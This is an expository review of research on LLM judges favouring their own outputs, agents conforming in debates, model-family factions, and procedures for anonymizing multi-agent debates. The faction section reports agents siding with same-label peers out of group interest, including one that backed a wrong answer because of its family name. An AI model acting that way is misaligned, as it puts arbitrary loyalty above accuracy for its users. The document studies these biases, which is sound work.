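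A strong model's coding mistakes are often subtle, which could inflate the ratio. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-OSS-120B and 12.3 against a large Qwen model. These estimates are imprecise, but all are well above 1. GPT-5 was an outlier. Before this correction, GPT-OSS-120B had a ratio of 6.0, and the other ten judges ranged from 0.8 to 2.2.

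On HealthBench, whose requirements for medical advice are partly subjective, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a committee of judges did, after adjusting for its usual leniency. Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite bias, wrongly approving its own failures about 0.7 times as often as those of unrelated models.

The same study tested the two older explanations on nine open-weight judges. The table gives the ratio for the quarter of answers that each judge found least surprising, then for the judge's own answers, split by whether it identified them as its own. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. IFEval tests whether models follow simple instructions, such as writing without commas.

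| Test set | Least surprising answers | Own answers that the judge recognized | Own answers that it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity fully explained the bias, the ratio would fall to 1 when the judge compares its own answers with equally familiar ones from other models. It did not fall to 1 on LiveCodeBench, and on HealthBench the remaining bias was tiny. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. Familiarity alone therefore does not explain the bias in code, but little can be concluded from these results about the other two tasks, where there was little bias to explain.

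Recognition is a better predictor of self-preference, at least for code. Judges were lenient toward their own programs when they recognized them and harsher than usual when they did not. However, Pombal and colleagues did not control which programs a judge recognized. A judge may be more likely to claim a program as its own if the program looks correct, so the good impression could lead to the recognition. One way to check would be to test whether judges are also lenient toward other models' programs that they mistake for their own.

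### "Your own selection"

A judge doesn't need to recognize its own writing if the experimenter tells it which answer it wrote, and the experimenter can label the answers falsely. Panickssery and colleagues briefly tested this by swapping the labels on summaries. On XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the CNN summaries or with Llama 2 as judge.

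*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* more thoroughly separates the displayed author from the actual one. To exclude writing style, the researchers had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing prose. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

Without labels, judges showed an average self-preference of only 0.003 points, though individual judges varied considerably. This figure adjusts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Before these adjustments, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections an average of 1.09 points higher than other models', GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Kimi's gap may partly reflect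 quality, since nearly every judge liked its selections.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally. The judge then scored each selection six more times. The prompt called it "your own selection" three times and the work of "another language model" three times. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The true author made a difference of 0.02 points, which was not significant.

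All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how these scores compared with their earlier, unlabeled ones. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points for selections labeled as its own and barely changed them for selections labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 left its "own" scores almost unchanged and lowered its "other" scores by 0.34. Six judges raised their "own" scores and lowered their "other" scores. The gap between labels was nearly the same for Claude and GPT-5.5, at 0.30 and 0.32 points. The unlabeled scores came from a separate run with a different prompt, so whether a judge favored itself or penalized other models is less certain than the gap between labels.

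The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The effect of the "own" label varied by criterion. It raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Perhaps a judge that rates a proposal as more original also tends to rate it as harder to carry out.

### Why do debaters give up their answers?

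These results seem to conflict with the debates that Choi, Zhu and Li ran, in which agents mostly moved toward their peers. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, agents with the ownership mark kept their own answer in fewer than half of their disagreements. Judges tend to favor text labeled as their own, so one might expect debaters to keep their own answers.

Part of the conflict comes from how the question is framed. An agent with no preference between two answers would keep its own at most half the time, and less often if it sometimes chose a third. In the anonymous debates that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, agents gave up their own answer in more than half of disagreements in 15 of the 20 combinations. Agents therefore often give up an answer even when they don't know whose it is, and the result to explain is that the mark made them do so more often.

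Judges and debaters also compare different kinds of texts. A judge usually compares its own work with another model's, so it can favor a familiar style or recognize its own. In the debates, all five agents were copies of one model and both answers in a disagreement were equally typical of it, so a preference for familiar text would favor neither. Agents in the anonymous debates chose about evenly between the two answers overall, which gives this explanation some support. In a group of different models, the same preference could lead an agent to favor its own answer even if that answer weren't marked as its own.

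The results for the labels still point in opposite directions. Labeling a selection "your own selection" raised the judge's score for it, whereas agents shown "your most recent opinion" shifted toward their peer. One difference is that judges in the labeling experiment scored one selection at a time and saw nothing that contradicted their view of it, while a debating agent that disagrees with its peer always sees both answers.

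*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing its own first answer and receiving advice each affect whether a model changes its mind. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice supposedly from another language model, along with that model's accuracy. The advice agreed with the first choice, opposed it or was blank, and the answering model either could or could not see that choice.

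Seeing its own first answer made Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, much less likely to change it. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank or agreed with it. This matches the finding that judges are more favorable to answers labeled as their own.

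Opposition had the reverse effect. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with what probability theory would recommend. If a model is 75% sure of its choice and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the chance that the model was right should fall to

0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 56%,

so it should keep its answer. The models' confidence fell too far after opposing advice, and they gave such advice much more weight than advice that agreed with them. A debate combines the two influences: the agent sees its own answer, which makes it firmer, and an opposing one, which weakens it more than it should. Whether the agent switches depends on which is stronger. That could explain why "yours" helps a text in one experiment and seems to hurt it in another, without any change in how the model regards itself.

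But this account does not fully explain the effect of the mark. An anonymous debate also includes the opposing answer, so adding the mark should make an agent more stubborn, as the visible answer did for Gemma. In most of Choi and colleagues' debates, the mark made agents less stubborn. The account works only if an agent treats an answer as opposition mainly when it knows that the other answer is its own. Without the mark, the agent may see two candidates and choose between them, as a judge would. Neither study tested this.

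The instruction is another plausible cause. A judge is asked to compare quality, often with an explicit reminder to be impartial. A debating agent is instead asked for "an updated response", which it may take to mean a changed one. Only the version of the debate prompt with the mark singles out the peers' opinions for consideration.

No experiment has varied this instruction while keeping the ownership mark fixed, so the nearest evidence is indirect. Hao and colleagues found that explicitly asking GPT-4o to reconsider nearly doubled how often it changed an answer, which suggests the instruction may make models more likely to favor a peer's answer. But Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice too much weight even when told only "You can change your original answer if you want".

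A general distrust of their own text is probably not the cause, because the models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested found wrong arguments more persuasive when those arguments were labeled as their own. In that study, the text labeled as the model's own argued against the model's answer, so self-preference and deference to opposition both favored accepting it. In a debate, the opposing text comes from the peer, so self-preference favors the model's own answer while deference favors the peer's.

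## Do models side with peers from their own model family?

A model's preference for its own answers could extend to answers from related models. Models from one family, such as Qwen, share much of their training and style, and a prompt may also give them a shared name. They are also likely to share some mistakes, so an agent that trusts its own family over equally accurate models from other families loses part of the benefit of a mixed group.

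Soffer and colleagues tested whether models side with peers from their own family using scripted peers, and Del Giudice and colleagues tested this in mixed groups of live agents. In both studies, models sided with peers that shared their label, and an arbitrary color label had about as much effect as a family name.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues adapted an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. When people wrote their answers privately, fewer than 0.7% were wrong, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), so nearly all of the errors in the group setting came from the actors' influence.

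In the version for language models, twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered questions from nine sets. One was a text version of Asch's line task, and the others contained exam questions and logic puzzles. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly on its own. They then asked each of these again in a fresh session, after showing the model answers from seven peers who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. Conformity is the share of these questions on which the model then chose that option. Models did not see their earlier answers, so the ownership mark could not affect the results.

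One sentence in the system prompt stated the model's group, and a tag beside each peer's answer gave the peer's group. There were three kinds of label: one color versus another, AI assistants versus humans, and the model's own family versus GPT. Without labels, conformity was 13.3%. With labels, it averaged 16.7% across the three kinds when the peers were in the model's group and 7.6% when they were in the other.

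| Label | Majority from the model's group | Majority from the other group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |

The effect is in the same direction as in people but much smaller. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed 58% of the time to a majority from their own group and 8% of the time to one from another group. They compare both figures with a neutral rate of 32%, but this rate may not come from Abrams's participants, because they give the same one for Asch's experiment.

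Ten of the twelve models conformed more to a same-family majority than in the unlabeled condition, but the overall increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Without Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time even without labels, the increase is 4.4 points and clearly significant, but this is weak evidence because the model was left out on the basis of its results.

The comparison between the two labeled conditions is more informative because they differ only in the peers' tags, while the unlabeled prompt also lacks the sentence about group membership. A wrong majority labeled as a model's own family was more than twice as likely to mislead it as an identical majority labeled GPT. The gap of 9.5 points (95% interval 6.8 to 12.1) is far too large to be chance.

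The other family was always GPT, so some of this gap could reflect what models associate with that name. But color labels produced a larger gap, which suggests that dividing models into groups was enough to produce one. A majority labeled GPT also had less influence than an unlabeled majority, which is evidence against models simply deferring to famous names.

Among the outsiders, only a human majority had about as much influence as an unlabeled one. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to take human input seriously, or that the models assumed the unlabeled participants were human.

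Other kinds of shared identity may have a similar effect. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) gave agents personas and attributed the same wrong content to peers inside or outside an agent's group. Soffer and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents adopt wrong answers more often from peers that resemble them.

### When one peer is right

In Asch's experiment, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when one of a model's seven unlabeled peers gave the right answer, average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%. It fell slightly in all four models with at least 27 billion parameters but rose in five of the smaller ones. Most of the smaller models kept following the wrong answer until its supporters were nearly outnumbered.

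With labels, the ally's group mattered. The table shows conformity for the family labels.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's family | Correct ally called GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own family | 16.4% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT | 6.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |

A correct answer from GPT made models more likely to follow their own family's mistake. One possible reason is that a tag is easy to overlook when all seven peers have it, but a single different tag draws attention to the division and marks the right answer as an outsider's. Conformity also rose with a human ally among AI assistants, from 17.4% to 20.0%, though that increase is barely significant. In a group with models from several companies, a lone correction from another company's model could therefore backfire.

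### Does reasoning remove the preference?

The models in these tests had to reply with only a letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to explain their reasoning first, conformity to an unlabeled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the harmful effect of a GPT ally disappeared. With reasoning, neither a same-family majority nor a GPT majority had a significantly different effect from an unlabeled one. The researchers conclude that reasoning suppresses most identity effects.

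This conclusion is too strong for family labels. With reasoning, models followed a wrong majority 8.1% of the time when it was labeled as their own family and 4.7% of the time when it was labeled as GPT. The 3.3-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.5 to 5.1). Reasoning removed about two-thirds of the original gap, but the remaining errors depended heavily on the peers' family. Only the gap between AI and human majorities became too small to distinguish from zero.

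Every majority in the study was wrong, so any reduction in conformity counted as an improvement. A model that discounts GPT peers would presumably also ignore some of their correct answers, but the study could not detect this. The experiment also used scripted peers and only one round, so it cannot show whether the preference would grow or fade as agents answered one another.

### Safety credentials

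A credential, unlike a color, gives a model some reason to trust a peer. Soffer and colleagues described peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", or as lacking that status, and also varied what they told the model about its own status. The table averages results across the two credentials and again shows conformity to a wrong majority.

| What the model was told about itself | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
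|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Averaged over the top and bottom rows, the majority's influence rose by about 14 points when it had a credential and by about 7 when it had the same status as the model. A model without the credential still followed the credentialed majority more than it followed peers like itself.

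Here too, a correct ally without the credential increased conformity to a credentialed majority. The rate rose from 23.5% to 35.8%, the highest in the study, among models that had the credential, and from 19.6% to 28.6% among models that were told nothing about their own status. Group loyalty cannot explain the second increase, because those models had not been given a group. They may have distrusted the right answer because a peer that seemed less trustworthy supported it.

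A safety audit is little evidence of whether a system can compare lines or solve a logic puzzle. A few words in the prompt were also enough to claim one, so a peer could do so falsely. Hu and Qu likewise found that a label suggesting reliability mattered more than a bare mention of a speaker. Models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers when a repeated wrong answer was attributed to no one, 79.4% when it was attributed to a panel of expert professors, and 57.4% when it was attributed to numbered persons.

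### Factions in live groups

Del Giudice and colleagues studied whether family labels also divide agents that can choose whom to talk to. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight model families. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. Agents saw only the messages addressed to them.

The researchers used two games. In Leader Election, a group succeeded when one agent received at least three-quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, agents voted to remove one another until only a few remained, and each removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeded or failed together, so an agent gained nothing from helping its own model family.

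Depending on the condition, agents saw true family names, shuffled false names, colors or no group labels. Agents also saw false names for themselves, so a Qwen model might read that it was a GPT agent. Agents kept individual handles such as "agent_3" in every condition, so removing the group labels hid each peer's family but not which peer sent each message.

To detect factions, Del Giudice and colleagues first measured how often a message preceded agreement. For agents i and j, they calculated

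agreement(i → j) = rounds in which j's next vote matched the vote i had sent / rounds in which i had written to j.

If agent 1 wrote to agent 4 in five rounds, and agent 4's next vote matched agent 1's three times, the score is 0.6. The researchers checked whether agreement was higher between agents with the same label. They also ran a standard clustering algorithm on the counts of matching votes and compared its clusters with the labels. They called a group factional only if both tests showed a significant effect.

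Adjusted mutual information measures how closely the clusters match the labels. It is near 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. These results are for groups of twelve with three agents per family. In the color condition shown, the colors cut across the true families. The last row uses the same 198 GPQA-Diamond exam questions that Choi and colleagues used.

| Task | No labels | True names | False names | Colors |
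|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Exclusion | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | – |

Across both games and all group sizes, factions appeared in all 24 experiments that used family names, whether true or false, and in none of the 12 without labels. With false names, the clusters matched the announced families much better than they matched the real ones. In the groups of twelve shown here, the match with the real families was 0.04 in Leader Election, 0.03 in Exclusion and 0.13 on GPQA-Diamond.

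The agents would have had difficulty noticing a false name. In a separate test without labels, the models named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers. After reading a false label, they repeated it 78% of the time and gave their true family 11% of the time. Shared writing style also had little effect, since text from a model's real family was only slightly more predictable to it than text from other families.

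Agent 4 might have voted the same way as agent 1 without hearing from it, so a matching vote does not prove persuasion. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore also measured the probability each model assigned to its peers' votes just before it responded. When labels were shown, models assigned higher probabilities to votes from peers that shared their label, even when the label was false.

The factions may form because agents need a way to coordinate, as well as because they trust their own kind. In Leader Election, only the family name distinguishes one candidate from another, so it is a convenient basis for agreement. When there are several family names, agents end up backing several rival candidates. In one Exclusion run, an agent told that it was a Nemotron model planned to coordinate a removal with other Nemotron agents, which looks more like a search for allies than a judgment of their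 reliability. Other agents, however, argued from group interest. A Qwen model told that it was GPT wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence" and switched its vote to another supposed GPT agent.

### What the factions cost

In the GPQA-Diamond test, agents discussed a question with a correct answer while electing a representative, whose answer became the group's. This gave them a better basis for choosing a candidate than a name. Factions still formed, which suggests that the lack of any other reason to choose a candidate was not their only cause.

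The table compares groups that saw true family names with unlabeled groups. The ratios adjust for whether the families were equal in size. Tokens are the units of text the agents generated.

| Task | Agents | Rounds, relative to no labels | Tokens, relative to no labels | Success without labels | Success with true names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 100% | 96% |
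| Leader Election | 12 | 1.46 | 1.82 | 99% | 86% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 1.38 | 1.86 | 99% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 100% | 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 83% | 50% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 82% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 72% | 64% |

Labels can interfere with reaching a decision in the games. Including tokens from failed runs, labeled groups used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per success as unlabeled groups. The table omits Exclusion with 25 agents, where no labeled group succeeded, because even unlabeled groups succeeded in only 8 of 100 runs.

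On GPQA-Diamond, the success rate with labels was 0.91 times the unlabeled rate for nine agents and 0.89 times for twelve. A group also failed if it elected nobody within 20 rounds, even if most of its agents had the right answer, so these ratios don't show how much less accurate the agents' answers became. The success rate of unlabeled groups fell by almost ten points when they grew from nine to twelve agents, which suggests that electing a representative was often the harder part. In a debate that ends with a simple majority vote, the same factions might lower the success rate much less.

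Labels can still affect the answer itself. In one transcript, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for a Qwen peer with a wrong one, partly because "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, it read arguments from that peer and another Qwen agent and adopted their answer. The group then elected the peer and submitted the wrong answer. The arguments may have persuaded the agent on their merits, since they raised a technical point it had not considered, but the family name had already influenced its vote.

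True names offered no clear advantage over false ones. Groups of nine answered 75% of the questions successfully with true names and 72% with false names, both below the 82% without labels. Any knowledge the agents had of each family's real strengths did not make up for the harm caused by the division.

### Newer models and learned favoritism

The models in both studies were open-weight and fairly small. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including some recent ones, on a different task. Each agent belonged to one of two groups with arbitrary names and divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favoritism as the difference between the two amounts.

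When agents could not keep any points, many models strongly favored their own group based on its name alone. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, gave its own group 9.6 more points. When agents could keep points for themselves, the difference fell to 2.3. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism in either version.

This even-handedness was less stable than it looked. Chen then gave agents a scripted record of ten earlier rounds and hid the labels when the agents chose.

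| Model | Each group had favored itself | Everyone had divided evenly | The agent's group had favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Astra and Sonnet largely copied the pattern they had seen, while Opus copied generosity toward the other group more readily than favoritism toward its own. Chen concludes that most of the favoritism is conformity to observed behavior. The favoritism persisted without group labels as long as the agents could recognize one another by fixed handles. In a mixed debate, a few partisan agents might therefore lead other models to take sides when they would not have done so on their own. But sharing points is different from trusting an answer, and no experiment has yet tested whether these newer models show the same pattern on questions of fact.

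### Are the models acting out a famous experiment?

Language models' training data includes descriptions of Asch's experiment and many others like it, so a model that goes along with seven wrong peers may be imitating the participants in such studies. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested one version of this explanation by presenting the same line task either as a routine group task or as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment.

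GPT-OSS-120B never followed the wrong majority in the routine version, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some replies, it stated the correct answer and then chose the group's. When Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, naming the experiment still raised conformity from 0% to 39.2%. Conformity in two Llama models stayed close to zero in every version.

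These results show that naming the experiment can produce conformity, but they don't show that models recognize it unprompted. The name might also work as an instruction, since mentioning a conformity experiment hints at the expected behavior. Soffer and colleagues never named Asch, but their system prompt told models they were taking part in a study, which could have been enough for some to guess its purpose.

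The objection is most serious for results from close copies of well-known experiments. The line task is the clearest case, though it was only one of the nine sets of questions. The objection also applies to the color labels, which follow a design that Henri Tajfel and colleagues made famous in 1971 by showing that people favor their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Chen's results add to this suspicion, because deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" from one model's prompt cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, which suggests that the original wording may have encouraged the model to show loyalty.

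Several findings don't fit the idea that models simply reenact Asch's experiment. Asch's participants conformed much less once they had an ally, but the models that Soffer and colleagues tested did not. Each model also conformed most on the questions that other models found hardest, which suggests that uncertainty played a role. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested, but mainly toward answers close to the model's own. Distant answers had a negligible effect, whereas Asch's participants conformed to answers that were plainly wrong.

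The family factions are less likely to be re-enactments of a classic experiment, since neither the two games nor the GPQA-Diamond test copies one. The agents could still have been acting out a more general story about rival teams. That wouldn't change the measured harm, because rounds spent on role-play are still wasted. But the harm might not appear in ordinary software, where nothing suggests a contest. Even the GPQA-Diamond prompt called the task a "Consensus Game". A better test would put the same family names in routine message headers and give the agents ordinary work, with no mention of a game or a study.

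## How are identities hidden, and what still gives an author away?

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to collect forecasts from human experts without holding a meeting, where they might defer to a senior colleague. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. The process usually continues for several rounds.

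Delphi hides who the other experts are, but it cannot hide an estimate from the person who made it. A language model's own answer can be hidden from it, because a model normally keeps no memory between requests and can identify its own answer only if the prompt or chat history reveals it. However, Delphi hides style better than a typical debate between models does, because the coordinator's summary removes most traces of the experts' own wording.

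In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *LLM Council*, a program that puts a user's question to several models and hides their names while they assess one another's answers. By default, the models are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The program labels their answers "Response A" to "Response D" and sends all four to every model, which ranks them from best to worst. Each model therefore ranks its own answer too, without being told which one it is. The program averages the ranks, and a "chairman" model then writes the final answer. The exchange is simpler than a debate because the council members never revise their answers.

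The anonymity has two gaps. First, the letters follow the order of the models in the settings file, so GPT-5.1 is "Response A" whenever it replies. The other models cannot learn this, since each request is separate. But if they tend to favor whatever comes first, GPT-5.1 benefits on every question, and averaging the rankings does not remove a bias they share. Second, the chairman receives every answer and every ranking with the model's name attached. The default chairman is Gemini 3 Pro, so it weighs its own answer, under its own name, against those of three competitors. A later tool on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is also called *LLM Council* and closes the first gap by shuffling the answers before the models rank them.

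### The procedure, step by step

A fuller procedure for a debate has five steps.

1. Remove names from every message. This covers headers, system prompts and the output of other components, as well as any sentence in which a model names itself or its developer.
2. Start a new session for each reply, and put the reader's own previous answer among the others, in the same format and without a mark.
3. List the answers in a random order, drawn separately for each reader.
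4. Give the answers fresh handles in every round.
5. Keep the key, which links handles to agents, where only the controlling program can read it.

In the cube example, agent 1 first answered A, agent 2 answered C and agent 3 answered D. The key for the first exchange might look like this.

| Reader | Response P | Response Q | Response R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 3's answer (D) | Agent 1's answer (A) | Agent 2's answer (C) |
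| Agent 2 | Agent 2's answer (C) | Agent 3's answer (D) | Agent 1's answer (A) |
| Agent 3 | Agent 2's answer (C) | Agent 1's answer (A) | Agent 3's answer (D) |

Agent 1 sees three texts headed P, Q and R, and nothing else from the table. The handles start at P because the question already has options A to D, and an agent could easily confuse "Response A" with option A. The program draws a new table before the next exchange.

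Each step blocks a different cue. Without names, an agent cannot react to a rank, a developer or a family. Without the ownership mark or an earlier reply in its chat history, it has no explicit sign of which answer is its own. Random order stops position from revealing this, as it would if the agent's own answer always came first. Fresh handles prevent an agent from following one author through the debate. The program still needs the key to record which agents changed their answers, but a model acting as judge or chairman does not.

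References inside the answers can also cause problems. In one anonymous debate that Choi and colleagues print, the agent ends by endorsing "Agent 1's reasoning". If the program passes that reply to another round and changes the order of the answers, "Agent 1" may point to the wrong one. A phrase such as "I still think" would show that its author had held the same view before. A designer can ask agents to write self-contained answers, or can delete such phrases.

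### Two prompts side by side

Choi and colleagues used a short version of this procedure with one peer per agent. Their standard and anonymous prompts differ as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Standard | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The question | The question |
| Reader's own answer | Under "This was your most recent opinion" | No separate place |
| Introduction to the opinions | "Based on the following other agents' opinions" | "Based on the following opinions from agents" |
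| Opinions listed | Agent Opinion 1: the peer's answer | Agent Opinions 1 and 2: both answers, in random order |
| Instruction | "Consider these agents' opinions to provide an updated response" | The same |

The printed transcripts suggest that the anonymous prompt works as intended. In one, the agent writes that "both agents have different opinions" and weighs the two cases, apparently without recognizing one as its own.

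Conversely, the ownership mark does not guarantee that an agent keeps track of who said what. For one medical question, an agent had to choose which lymph nodes to examine first in a man with cancer at the tip of the tongue. It chose the nodes under the chin, while its peer argued that the tip of the tongue drains mainly to nodes deep in the neck. Although the prompt kept the two opinions apart, the agent then wrote that it had itself "mentioned" the deep nodes, and switched to its peer's answer. The mark can therefore change an agent's answer even when the agent doesn't use the information correctly.

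### What shuffling can and cannot do

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of its place in a list, as some judges of news summaries did. If the authors' answers always appear in the same order in a debate, this bias looks like a preference for an author.

Suppose an agent finds three answers equally good, and in such cases picks the first in the list 30% of the time, the second 20% and the third 50%. If the program always puts the agent's own answer first, the agent keeps it 30% of the time. If the order is random, each answer's chance is

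(30% + 20% + 50%) / 3 ≈ 33%,

whoever wrote it. Shuffling does not make any single reply fairer, since the third answer still has an undeserved advantage. It only ensures that no author gets that advantage more often than another.

To cancel the bias on a single question, the program has to ask more than once. If it moves the top answer to the bottom after each request, three requests put each of three answers in every position once. Five answers need five requests per agent per round, which is far fewer than the 120 possible orders but still five times as many as asking once.

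We don't know how much of the benefit of anonymization comes from shuffling, because Choi and colleagues changed the "your most recent opinion" mark and the order of opinions together, and Dietrich's test of the TRUST system did not vary the order. Separating the effects would take four versions of the debate prompt, with and without the mark, each with a fixed and a random order. The most informative new version would keep the mark but sometimes put the marked opinion last.

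Three pairs of transcripts printed by Choi and colleagues are a small hint that order is not the whole explanation. Each pair shows the same two answers with and without the mark, and the random draw happened to give the anonymous prompt the same order as the standard one. The agent adopted its peer's answer every time with the mark and gave its original answer every time without it. However, the researchers picked these examples to illustrate their argument, and the prompts also differed in wording.

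### Handles that stay the same

A neutral handle hides an author only until someone learns something about its owner. Chen tested this in the point-sharing game. After ten rounds, each agent had a log of about thirty events, such as a gift of four points from "A7 (Blue team)". The agent then divided points between two of the peers it had played with.

Hiding the group labels during this final choice did not make the agents impartial, because an agent choosing between A7 and A2 could look both up in its log. When Chen replaced the two candidates' handles with new random ones and left the log unchanged, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The drop was 5.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 10.0 for GPT-5.6-luna. In a repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5, favoritism fell from 6.58 points to 0.11.

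Fresh handles did little to reduce favoritism while the group labels were still visible. The change was within 0.4 points on 11 of the 15 models and at most 1.4 on the rest. Agents could identify a candidate's group from either the label or a fixed handle, so an agent that could read "Blue team" next to a candidate didn't need to recognize the individual.

Handles also seem to reveal less in larger groups. When Chen increased group size from two to nine agents, the favoritism that GPT-4.1-mini had picked up from its history fell from 5.95 points to 3.49. Chen attributes this to the difficulty of working out who belongs to which group when there are more names to remember.

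Nobody has repeated this test with a debate about facts, but the results fit those of Del Giudice and colleagues. Their agents kept handles such as "agent_3" throughout but formed no factions without group labels. Those agents had never learned which family "agent_3" belonged to, whereas Chen's agents had the groups in their logs. A fixed handle seems to preserve what agents already know about an author, without creating a bias by itself.

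Agents could gain that knowledge from the debate itself. After a few rounds, an agent might notice that "Agent 2" made an arithmetic mistake earlier, or has never changed its answer. If the same group goes on to a new question, this reputation stays attached to the handle. If a system prompt or another agent's message addresses an agent as "Agent 2", the handle also marks which messages are that agent's own.

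### Names that arrive by another route

Larger systems pass information between models at several points, so a name removed from one message can still appear in another. Dietrich examined this in TRUST, where names reached the agents through both the fact-checker's report and their peers' messages. Names also went to a supervisor, but the supervisor was a fixed rule for combining scores, so no model read them there. A similar leak to the chairman in Karpathy's program would matter, because that chairman is a language model.

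In Dietrich's study, agents scored 30 political statements from −2 to +2 for factual argument, respect toward others and emotional appeal. Each group evaluated every statement five times in each version. Dietrich lowered the amount of disagreement needed to trigger a second round so that there would be more revisions to study.

His adapted version of the IBC measures how far an agent moves toward its peers. The change in each score between rounds counts as positive if the agent moved toward its peers' average and negative if it moved away. In one example, GPT-5.2 scored a statement about the minimum wage 0 for factual argument, while its peers gave −1 and 0. It then lowered its score to −1, which counts as +1. The full change counts even though GPT-5.2 went past the peers' average of −0.5. Unlike the original IBC, the adapted version doesn't measure the effect of the ownership mark, because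 the agents still knew which scores were their own.

The table shows the average movement toward peers with all names visible, minus the average movement with names hidden. A positive number means agents followed their peers more when they could see the names.

| Group | Names hidden in peers' messages | Names hidden in peers' messages and the fact-checker's report |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
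| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.2 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

All of these effects are small, and none is statistically significant. With names visible, agents moved 0.22 to 0.65 points toward their peers on average, so most of the movement happened whether or not they knew who the peers were. The largest effect was in the GPT group, which also disagreed least often. In the test of peers' messages, that group reached a second round in only 58 of 150 runs with names visible.

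Dietrich concludes that the two channels cancel out, so hiding names in only one of them makes a real bias look absent. The design gives little support for this. When only the peers' names changed, the fact-checker's name was visible in both versions, so its effect should drop out of the comparison. A result near zero suggests that the peers' names had little effect, unless agents react differently to one name when they have also seen the other.

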